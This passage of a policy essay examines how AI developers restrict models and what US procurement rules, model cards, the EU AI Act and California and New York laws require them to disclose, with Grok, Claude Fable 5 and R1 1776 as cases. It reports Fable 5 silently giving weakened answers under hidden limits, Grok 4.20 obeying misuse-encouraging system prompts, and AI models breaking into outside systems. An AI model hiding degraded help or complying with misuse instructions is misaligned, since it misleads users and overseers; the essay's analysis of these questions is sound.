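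xAI had a measure of its own. For the September card, it asked Grok 4 Fast pairs of questions on political topics, and another model judged whether the two answers differed in how favourable they were. The judge gave 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some and 1 for significant bias. Grok averaged 0.79 when it reasoned before answering and 0.89 when it did not. An average of 0.79 means that the judge must have given at least 58% of the pairs the worst mark. The score doesn't indicate which side Grok favoured, and some differences may have been justified by the facts. Still, it is a poor result for a company that aims to build "truth-seeking" models, and xAI deserves credit for publishing it.

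### The published prompts after November 2025

xAI left both the score and the link to its prompts out of its next card. The table covers four cards, ending with the one for Grok 4.6, which xAI published under its new trading name, SpaceXAI.

| Model card | What it gives about system prompts | Political-bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | Link to the published prompts | 0.79 and 0.89 |
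| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | No text or link | None |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | No text or link | None |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | A general description of their purpose | None |

The company last updated the published prompts on 18 November 2025, the day after the date on xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page still showed no later update to the prompts, although the company had updated other projects there that month. It had released at least three models since the November update, including Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered in July.

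The prompts have very likely changed since the November list of published prompts. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a mode in which several copies of the model work together, each with its own instructions, and the November list includes no such instructions. The card also suggests that prompts now matter more. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 follows system prompts better than its predecessors did, and that this made it easier to misuse. In tests with system prompts that encouraged misuse, it complied 32% of the time, compared with 16% for Grok 4.

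The company is still open in some ways. In July 2026 it released the source code of its programming tool, Grok Build, including the system prompt, as Willison noted. In its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), SpaceXAI also promises to "never silently downgrade intelligence" or switch users to another model. That would rule out what Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. But the promise concerns ability, so SpaceXAI could add a political instruction to an unpublished prompt without breaking the promise.

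The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published no system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic had been publishing the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, with a log of changes but without the descriptions of the model's tools. By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major laboratory that published the prompts for its chat products.

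### Employees, the owner and the review process

xAI blamed an employee in February and an unauthorised editor in May. In July it blamed code and wording, which left open who had written the lines and whether the review process it had promised in May had approved them.

Musk sometimes announces changes to Grok himself, which makes his role easier to see. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk told users he would "fix that by morning". Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question by chance, so without Musk's earlier promise, one changed answer would be weak evidence of a deliberate change.

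Musk's control over Grok is far from complete. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* observed in May 2025 that Grok often contradicted him on immigration and transgender issues, and the leftward shifts in the New York Times test also suggest that xAI could not steer every answer as he wanted. But xAI's May safeguards were meant to stop employees from acting alone. They do not protect against a change that Musk wants, because it would pass review as a normal product decision.

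Most of the consequences came from xAI itself, which reversed the edits, apologised and changed its procedures. One outside consequence was that a planned partnership with the US government fell through after the July posts, according to 404 Media. xAI released Grok 4 the day after those posts without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI published a card later.

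In March 2026, X was again investigating racist posts by Grok, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). This time, the published prompts were almost four months old, so readers couldn't use them to check whether a new instruction was responsible. Even an up-to-date log would have shown only what changed and when. To make someone answerable for an edit, xAI would also have to record who requested it and who approved it, including when that person was Musk.

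## The US federal purchasing rule on ideological edits

A US federal agency that buys Grok can ask to see the system prompts that SpaceXAI no longer updates in public. This is allowed under a purchasing rule that President Trump set out in Executive Order 14319 in July 2025. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, turned the order into instructions for agencies that December. The rule doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers, but a developer that wants federal business may have to explain what it has done to influence the political views in its model's output.

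### Two principles and an exception

The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), begins with complaints about particular models. One changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Trump blamed "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, but that it must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda.

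Agencies may therefore buy only language models built according to two principles. *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means that a model is a nonpartisan tool and doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

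Under the first half of that exception, a user who asks for a speech against a carbon tax can get a one-sided speech. The second half covers judgments that the user did not request but can easily find out about. Trump instructed OMB to let vendors meet this requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. On that reading, a vendor could sell the government a slanted model if it was open about the slant.

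Neither the order nor OMB's memorandum defines "readily accessible". In July 2025, xAI had published its instruction telling Grok to treat opinions in the media as biased, so that instruction might have qualified for the exception, but the line about offending people would not have because it was unpublished.

The word "intentionally" also narrows the neutrality principle. A model that picked up a slant from its training data would not breach it, though any false answers could still breach the truth-seeking principle.

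### What an agency can request

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set out two levels of documentation. Russell Vought is OMB's director, and officials know his memorandum as M-26-04. For every language model it buys, an agency must request at least four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which describes what customers may and may not do with the model;
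- a model, system or data card;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report output that violates the principles.

Most large developers already publish the first three, so an agency learns little at this level that it couldn't have found online. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for more, and Vought suggests that public-facing models may need it. The table lists the main requests at this enhanced level, each with a case where a full answer would have been informative.

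| What the agency can request | What a full answer could have revealed |
|---|---|
| Steps in training that affect how factual the output is | DeepSeek's training of R1 on political topics |
| System prompts, especially on uncertain or disputed subjects | The unpublished lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts |
| Types of output that filters restrict | The subjects that Fable 5's classifiers cover |
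| Training outside the United States, and the country | The Chinese model underneath a Japanese company's product |
| Changes made to comply with another government's regulations | Changes made under China's content rules |
| Results and methods of bias tests | The political-bias score that xAI left out of its later cards |
| Changes by a vendor that did not develop the model | Perplexity's retraining of R1 |

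This list works well for finding restrictions on viewpoint. It includes comparisons between languages where necessary, which matters because Chinese models suppress more in Chinese than in English. It is less useful for finding restrictions on skills. An agency following the list would probably not have learned how far Anthropic reduced the hacking ability of Opus 4.7, since that has little to do with bias or factual accuracy. No item covers who inside the company ordered a change.

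The item about other governments also has a gap. It covers regulations from American states and foreign governments, such as China's, but not from the US federal government. A developer that retrained its model to please federal officials would not have to list that change.

Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding weights and other sensitive technical data where practicable. This protects trade secrets, but an agency without the weights or a pre-edit copy of the model mostly has to rely on the vendor's account of what changed. It can learn even less if it buys through a reseller, which may know little about how the developer trained the model.

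The penalties give vendors a reason to answer carefully. Vought tells agencies to make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that agencies can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor must then pay the costs of taking the model out of service. The memorandum exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the rule to them where practicable. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, but the order has no end date.

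### From disclosure to neutral answers

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The Department of Energy sent its contracting officers *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) on 8 May, with a contract clause attached. By default, a model's answers must not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must test for bias, check every year that the model still complies, and correct any material bias the department finds, at no extra charge. If the contractor doesn't correct the bias within a set period, the department can withhold payment, switch off particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluations, or seek to terminate the contract.

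Parts of this clause would be useful regardless of its politics. The contractor must give written notice before making material changes to training data, safety policies or content moderation that are likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of the answers. It must also document the subjects on which the model is less reliable and warn users about them. A chemist at the department whose model had lost some chemistry knowledge through unlearning would therefore have a fair chance of hearing about it, unlike the swimming pool attendant.

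The clause leaves out OMB's questions about foreign governments and training abroad. It also excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department considered the rule too complicated to apply to research for now and promised further guidance.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many other agencies use, took longer and revised its position more. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), prohibited ideological judgments, with no exception for those a user could see. It also prohibited models from refusing government requests because of the vendor's own policies, but would not have required vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor that enforced its policies with a classifier would presumably have had to switch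 it off for federal users, while one that had trained refusals into the weights could have left them there.

GSA dropped the ban on such refusals in its June draft. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes other concessions in that draft. A contractor would receive specific written notice of a violation and enough information to understand the finding, and would not have to hand over weights, source code or trade secrets.

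The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that it no longer bans partisan judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government kept the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend the model at any time. Contractors must report a material change within seven days if it materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes the output less truthful or otherwise worse. Silent degradation of the kind Anthropic introduced in June would seem to count as making the output worse if it affected a federal customer's work.

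The table shows how the exception for visible judgments fared as officials turned the order into contract terms.

| Text | Requirement on ideology | Whether disclosing a judgment excuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No intentional partisan or ideological judgments | Yes, if the user can readily see it |
| OMB memorandum, December 2025 | The same | It keeps the exception but treats documents mainly as evidence of compliance |
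| GSA draft, March 2026 | The same | No |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No promoting or disadvantaging any party, ideology or viewpoint by default | No, only a user's explicit request does |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | None as such; "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | The question no longer arises |

The Energy Department's instruction repeats the order's exception in its list of definitions but leaves it out of the clause that contractors sign. Telling the buyer about a slant could protect a vendor under the order, but it would be admitting a breach of the department's clause, so the vendor has less incentive to be honest.

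Other agencies have followed, including the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), whose instruction also covers existing contracts. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Defense Department sent out template contract language on 20 October. The official responsible said compliance with the White House directives was mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording to the risk of the purchase.

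### Enforcement, and the dispute with Anthropic

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case of an agency withholding payment or ending a contract because a model breached the two principles. Most of the clauses are only months old, and a vendor that corrected a problem after a private warning might never appear in a public record.

The government did use its power as a customer against Anthropic in 2026, for a different reason. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that all federal agencies were ordered to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted defence contractors' use of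 Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal grounds. A judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one, which Defense News called a victory for Trump and the Pentagon in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

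None of this enforced the rule on ideology, but the Pentagon has linked ideology to usage restrictions. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) explains that the department now takes "responsible AI" to mean systems free of ideological "tuning" and of any usage restrictions beyond those in law. A developer's refusal to help with surveillance and a political slant in its model's answers would therefore both fail the department's definition. The dispute also showed other vendors that they can lose more than one contract by disagreeing with the Pentagon.

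### Tests with paired prompts

Vought's example of a bias test is the *prompt pair*, in which the tester makes the same request twice and changes only the political side. For instance, the tester might ask for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and then for one against. A grader compares how readily the model complied with each request and how thorough and well argued the two answers are.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 such pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, itself at 94%, GPT-5 at 89% and Llama 4 at 66%. Anthropic separately measured how often models refused (3% for Sonnet 4.5) and how often their answers acknowledged opposing views (28% for Sonnet 4.5).

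For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, with slants ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model then graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the answering model's own or covering only one side. The GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias, but most of those answers have nothing to do with politics.

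A paired test is good at finding unequal treatment. It can show that a model will write a flyer against one president but refuses to write one against another, and nobody has to decide which president deserves criticism. An agency can also run the test without the developer's help.

But equal treatment can hide a restriction. A model that refuses both requests, or gives two equally empty answers, can look even-handed, which is why Anthropic's separate count of refusals matters. Comparing the answers can also miss an omission that affects both. And some questions have one correct answer. If a tester asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and then for evidence that they don't, a truthful model should respond very differently, so a high neutrality score could reflect a failure of truth-seeking.

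The result also depends heavily on who writes the pairs and how strictly the grader marks them. Grok 4 did very well on Anthropic's test, two months after Grok 4 Fast did badly on xAI's own. Both the models and the tests were different, so the gap doesn't prove that either company was wrong. Still, an agency could not sensibly rank vendors using a single score from each. OMB wisely included the method as well as the result in its list, and GSA reserved the right to run its own tests on every model.

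Even a reliable test would not show whether a difference came from training or from the system prompt. The documents in the enhanced tier are more useful for finding the source, if they are complete.

### Arguments over the rule

The strongest argument for the rule is that the original order relies on disclosure instead of a ban. Any customer can decide what to buy, and a civil servant who uses a model to summarise research has good reason to want to know whether its developer adjusted the conclusions. The order also told OMB not to be too prescriptive and to let vendors take different approaches. Some critics accept part of this argument. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias".

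She objected to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which could mean very different things to different people. She worried that officials might deem certain content ideological and stop working with the company that produced it. In August her organisation and three others had asked GSA to remove the principles from its draft, calling them ill-defined, according to EPIC (2026), one of the four. *Governance as a “Blocker”* makes a similar complaint about the Pentagon, which has made "model objectivity" a main purchasing standard without defining it.

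Defenders of the rule could reply that contracts often contain broad terms, and that a warning and time to make corrections let the government and the vendor work out what the terms mean. That helps the vendor involved, but other vendors learn nothing from a private settlement, and an official who interprets the terms case by case has a lot of discretion.

The order's vague terms are a particular problem because it is specific about only one ideology. Its definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately described research on unconscious bias would satisfy the truth-seeking principle, but an official who read the definition literally might object to the model. A cautious vendor could train its model to say less about such subjects. Since developers tend to sell much the same model to everyone, the public might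 get vaguer answers too.

Officials have reduced this risk somewhat. OMB left the mention of DEI out of its wording of the neutrality principle. GSA put it back in March and removed it in June. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which also signed the August letter, told Will that the final GSA clause still left a little room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor", but offered less opportunity for political abuse than the earlier drafts.

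Vendors had a more practical complaint. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, whose platform gives customers access to other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control and asked GSA to withdraw the draft. A coalition of contractors argued that its members generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. GSA's switch to "reasonable efforts" answers much of this. The complaint is also weaker against the disclosure requirements, because a reseller can describe its own system prompt and filters even if it cannot vouch for the developer's training.

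Agencies could still request the documents if the neutrality principle were dropped. An agency run by either party would benefit from knowing about system prompts, filters and changes made for governments, and it could ask about them without deciding what counts as a dogma. Vendors would also have less reason to hide a slant, because admitting it would not put them in breach.

### Who sees the answers

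Neither the order nor the memorandum requires agencies to publish what vendors tell them. The Energy Department's contractors provide summaries of their bias tests to the government on request. GSA's March draft prohibited the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documents unless the law specifically required it. A journalist could request such documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but that law exempts confidential commercial information.

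This seems inconsistent with the order's exception, which depends on what the *end user* can see. The answers go to a contracting officer, who may never use the model. A clerk who relies on it every day might not know that the file exists. If the agency offers the model to the public as a chatbot, a person asking about her pension is even less likely to learn that a system prompt shaped the reply.

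Some of the answers need protection, such as the details of what triggers a filter on weapons questions. An agency seems to have less reason to keep secret a list of the governments whose rules a developer followed, or the result of a political-bias test. It could publish both next to the chatbot without exposing any weights or trade secrets.

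## Model cards, system cards and the records the law requires

Most large developers already publish a card with each major model, and federal agencies must request one from vendors, so the card is the obvious place to list restrictions. But the original design has no field for them, and the laws that now govern AI documentation in Europe, California and New York mostly don't require one.

### The original model card

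In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to help people choosing between models compare them on fairness as well as accuracy, and to help regulators know what to ask. The cards were meant to be short, a page or two according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists nine sections: basic facts about the model, its intended use, the conditions that may affect its performance, the performance measures, the evaluation data, the training data, the results, ethical questions, and any warnings or advice.

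The two sample cards described a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Each model does one job, and a developer would have little reason to deliberately make it worse at part of that job. Mitchell and colleagues were more concerned that a model might do well on average but badly for particular groups of people.

A developer could still mention a restriction in the existing "ethical considerations" section, which, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), covers the risks a developer foresees and how it mitigates them. Unlearning aimed at dangerous viruses would therefore fit there. A political edit would fit less well, because its developer may not regard it as mitigating a risk. If the section doesn't mention a restriction, readers can't tell whether there was none or the developer left it out.

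Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to report results separately for different groups, and for combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure. Reporting results by subject would be very useful for restrictions for the same reason. The damage that RMU did to introductory virology, for instance, hardly showed in the average exam score. A card with scores for each subject before and after the restriction would make such a loss plain.

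It is less clear who reads the cards. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* notes a concern that they serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model's output affects. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 cards and found that they had a moderate effect on downloads, so people who choose models do seem to give the cards some attention. The pool attendant from the first section doesn't download models, and a card would help her only if the shop had read it.

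### What recent cards record

The table compares what three cards already discussed, and the announcements that came with them, told readers about restrictions.

| | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June 2026, revised card) | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026) | R1 1776 (Perplexity, February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the developer remove? | Help with hacking, most biology and chemistry, bulk copying of answers, and frontier AI development | Some AI-research skills above about the level of Opus 5.5 | Refusals and official phrasing on about 300 topics, which the card does not list |
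| By what means? | Classifiers that pass flagged requests to an older model | Not stated | Further training on new answers, which Perplexity did not publish |
| On whose decision? | Anthropic's | Anthropic's | Perplexity's, with help from unnamed experts |
| Who was told? | Readers of the card, and users when a classifier steps in | Readers of the launch post | Readers of the card and launch announcement |
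| Who could check? | Testers, who can count refusals; the card also marks which tests ran with safeguards | Nobody outside, without scores from before and after the limit | Anyone, by comparing the weights with DeepSeek's |

Anthropic documented the June classifiers much better than the November limit on skills, although it wrote both cards within five months. A classifier is a separate part of the product, so a developer can name it, test the model with and without it, and notify users when it activates. A change made in training is harder to isolate and harder for outsiders to detect, so it needs documentation more.

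SpaceXAI's promise never to silently downgrade Grok's intelligence is useful because customers can hold the company to it, but they can't use it to find out which restrictions the company has already applied.

Disclosure seems to have worsened across the industry before these 2026 cards appeared. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a project that scores developers out of 100, found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people used the models after release. They tended to publish tests of capabilities and risks, though often without enough detail to repeat them. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly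 low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. If so, a developer might add a restrictions section once most of its rivals had one, but probably wouldn't be the first.

### Published rules for how a model should behave

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long public documents about how each company wants its models to behave, including what the models should decline to do and how they should treat disputed political questions. These documents help people tell whether a model's behavior is intended or a mistake. For example, if a model refuses a request that the rules allow, a user can cite the relevant passage when reporting the error.

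These documents set out intentions but don't record edits. Readers can't tell from a rule against helping with biological weapons whether the company trained the model to refuse, used unlearning, or put a classifier in front of it. They also can't tell which version of the model the company changed, or whether the change worked.

A company can also restrict a model in ways that readers of its published rules would not expect. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should be open about declining a task and should not pass off a watered-down result as full help, yet in June the company hid its limit on Fable 5. The constitution governs Claude's own choices, so Anthropic arguably didn't break it, but a customer who had read it would reasonably have expected to be told about the limit.

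### The European Union's documentation form

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a record of restrictions. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give a shorter set of information to businesses that build on the model. Under Annex XI, the technical documentation must include the training methods, the key design choices, and the reasons and assumptions behind those choices. Under Annex XII, the information for businesses must include the tasks the model is meant for and the acceptable use policy.

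Most of the practical detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers may sign to help show that they comply. Its Model Documentation Form marks who is entitled to each answer. The table lists the items most relevant to restrictions.

| Item in the form | Authorities, on request | Businesses building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Main steps of training, key design choices, and what the model is optimised for (about 400 words) | Yes | No |
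| How and why the developer made those choices (about 200 words) | Yes | No |
| Which earlier model this one modifies, if any | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Uses that the provider intends, or uses that it restricts (about 200 words) | Yes | Yes |
| Types and sources of training data | Yes | Yes |

A developer that ran unlearning after pretraining would probably have to mention it under the first item and explain it under the second. But 400 words is very little for describing the whole training of a large model. The form's sample answer covers post-training in one sentence, which says the model was trained on human preferences to make it more useful and better aligned with human values. A developer could follow that sample closely and leave out the unlearning.

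The item on restricted uses covers what customers may do with the model, such as whether they may use it for surveillance, not what the provider has made the model unable to do. System prompts and classifiers also have no obvious place in the form, because they belong to the product around the model. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, have extra duties. Section 2 of Annex XI mentions adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, so the authorities should get a fuller account from these providers, whose restrictions matter most.

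Businesses building on a model get neither of the first two items, even though a restriction may break their products. They can, however, request further information that they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A signatory must provide it, normally within 14 days, subject to protection for trade secrets. A vaccine company could therefore ask whether a developer had made the model worse at virology, but it would have to suspect this first.

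The public has no right to see the form. Signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing parts of it. Providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, but that is a poor guide to what a filter kept out or what unlearning later weakened. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, chatbots must also tell people that they are dealing with AI. In Europe, the pool attendant would now learn that an AI model had written the reply, but not that anyone had restricted the model.

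The Code's most useful rule for tracking restrictions may be that signatories must update the documentation when something relevant changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. An investigator could compare two versions to see when a training step appeared. Readers of the Fable 5 system card had no such official archive when Anthropic cut details of the hidden limits.

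### Companies that modify someone else's model

Perplexity edited R1 but didn't build it. Under the Code, a company that becomes the provider of a modified model has to document only its own modification. That seems fair, because Perplexity could describe its 300 topics but not how DeepSeek had pretrained R1. Teichmann (2026) argues for dividing duties along these lines more generally, according to who controls a risk, who can foresee it, who benefits and who can act.

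Most edits will never trigger the duty, however. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that a modifier should normally count as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Unlearning, refusal training and edits like Perplexity's generally take a tiny fraction of that. The threshold spares small firms that adapt a model to their own documents. But computing power is a bad measure of how much a restriction matters, because a few thousand training examples can change how a model answers questions about Taiwan.

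Models released under a free and open-source licence are also exempt, unless they pose systemic risk. Outsiders can examine such a model's weights but, as with R1 1776, can't tell from the weights alone which topics the developer meant to change.

### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, and order corrective measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that such a delay would not directly affect the Office's powers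 over model providers.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets another, and can be fined if it ignores that one too.

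None of the reported questions was about what developers had removed from their models. That is understandable, since several AI models had broken into outside systems a few weeks earlier, and the answers about testers' access may also help with checking restrictions. But the Office will have to choose its subjects carefully. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit has 36 staff. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

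Outsiders can report restrictions to the Office through its complaints tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, or another for businesses that build on general-purpose models. An employee who knew that a company had left an unlearning step out of the form could use the whistleblower channel. Without such a tip, the Office would have little reason to suspect the omission.

### California and New York

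American states require developers to publish information, while the EU mostly relies on confidential files. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers *frontier developers*, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". As in the EU form, those words most naturally refer to what customers are permitted to do with the model.

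Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the other steps they took under their published safety frameworks. A restriction on hacking or biology might appear in these summaries as a measure against such a risk. A system card that contains all this counts as the report.

The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, certain autonomous crimes or loss of control. So a developer can edit its model's views on immigration, or weaken its help for business rivals, without having to summarise anything. Training DeepSeek's R1 also almost certainly took far less computing power than the law's threshold.

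A large developer also decides, in its own framework, when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. A company could reasonably require one for a new round of unlearning. It could also decide that a system prompt change never requires one, and many of the changes to Grok were system prompt changes.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It would be sensible to disclose restrictions on models in the same way. Readers would then know that a developer had limited something and roughly why it withheld the details. Fable 5's users did not know this when they received weakened answers.

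The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, so the wording of a card could matter legally. Suppose a company says it protected against biological weapons by "removing" its model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, but its own retraining test showed that most of the knowledge comes back. That claim might well be misleading. A developer that honestly misunderstood its method would probably not be liable, because the rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill shows that legislators added this exemption late, when they also simplified the disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the penalty, which is now at most $1 million per violation.

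New York's RAISE Act has closely followed California's law since legislators amended it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the same transparency report as California, allows redactions on the same grounds and has the same rule on false statements. Repeat violations can cost a large developer up to $3 million each.

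New York's law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could in principle require every frontier model's card to include a section on restrictions, without a new statute. California's law gives no agency comparable power over the contents of the report.

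The federal government could challenge both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an order of 11 December 2025 in which President Trump told agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Yet on the same day, the White House budget office told agencies how to ask vendors about system prompts and filters, which neither state requires anyone to publish.

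### Cost, secrecy and length

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) objects to most of these requirements. It invests in AI startups, which it calls Little Tech, so it has an interest in keeping their costs down. Perault makes the firm's case in *AI Model Facts*, arguing that a law that punishes mistakes forces companies to check every statement carefully. A startup without a large company's lawyers has to take people away from its product to do this. Perault adds that the burden grows if each state requires something different, and that the market may have fewer competitors as a result.

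The cost argument has some force against the EU's rules, which apply well beyond the largest developers. It is weaker against California's and New York's, because few startups train models with 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A basic entry about a restriction should take little work, since a company that has run unlearning already knows it did. Measuring the side effects takes more. Jha and colleagues found that these varied greatly between models, so a developer would need to run its own tests. A small company might reasonably report only the tests it had done anyway.

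Perault also argues that many disclosure laws violate the First Amendment. American courts are most willing to uphold a required commercial disclosure if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. He cites two federal appeals rulings against California laws, one that made companies assess risks to children and one that made social networks report on their moderation policies. In his view, asking a developer to speculate about future harms or bias has the same defect.

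A restrictions entry can avoid much of this problem if it records what the developer did. A company can report as fact that it trained the model on 5,000 answers about immigration, but it might fairly refuse to publish the opinion that its answers on immigration are biased. Political edits would still be the riskiest to regulate, because even a neutral list of edited topics touches on controversial subjects. The federal purchasing rule largely avoids the difficulty, since vendors choose to sell to the government.

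As an alternative, Perault proposes a short fact sheet called AI Model Facts. It might list the model's knowledge cutoff, release date and languages, the location of the company's headquarters, links to the terms of service, and scores on well-established benchmarks. The sheet is short enough that a customer might read it, but it has nothing about restrictions. The headquarters is included partly because some people prefer an American model to a Chinese one, but it would be a poor substitute for information about restrictions. A product built by a Japanese company on a Chinese model would have a Japanese address, whatever the original developer had trained the model not to discuss.

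Perault would exempt companies that adapt someone else's model, because they can't vouch for how the original developer trained it. If policymakers want anything from these companies, he would limit it to facts they know. A company that edits a model knows about its own edit, so a short entry about that edit would meet his condition.

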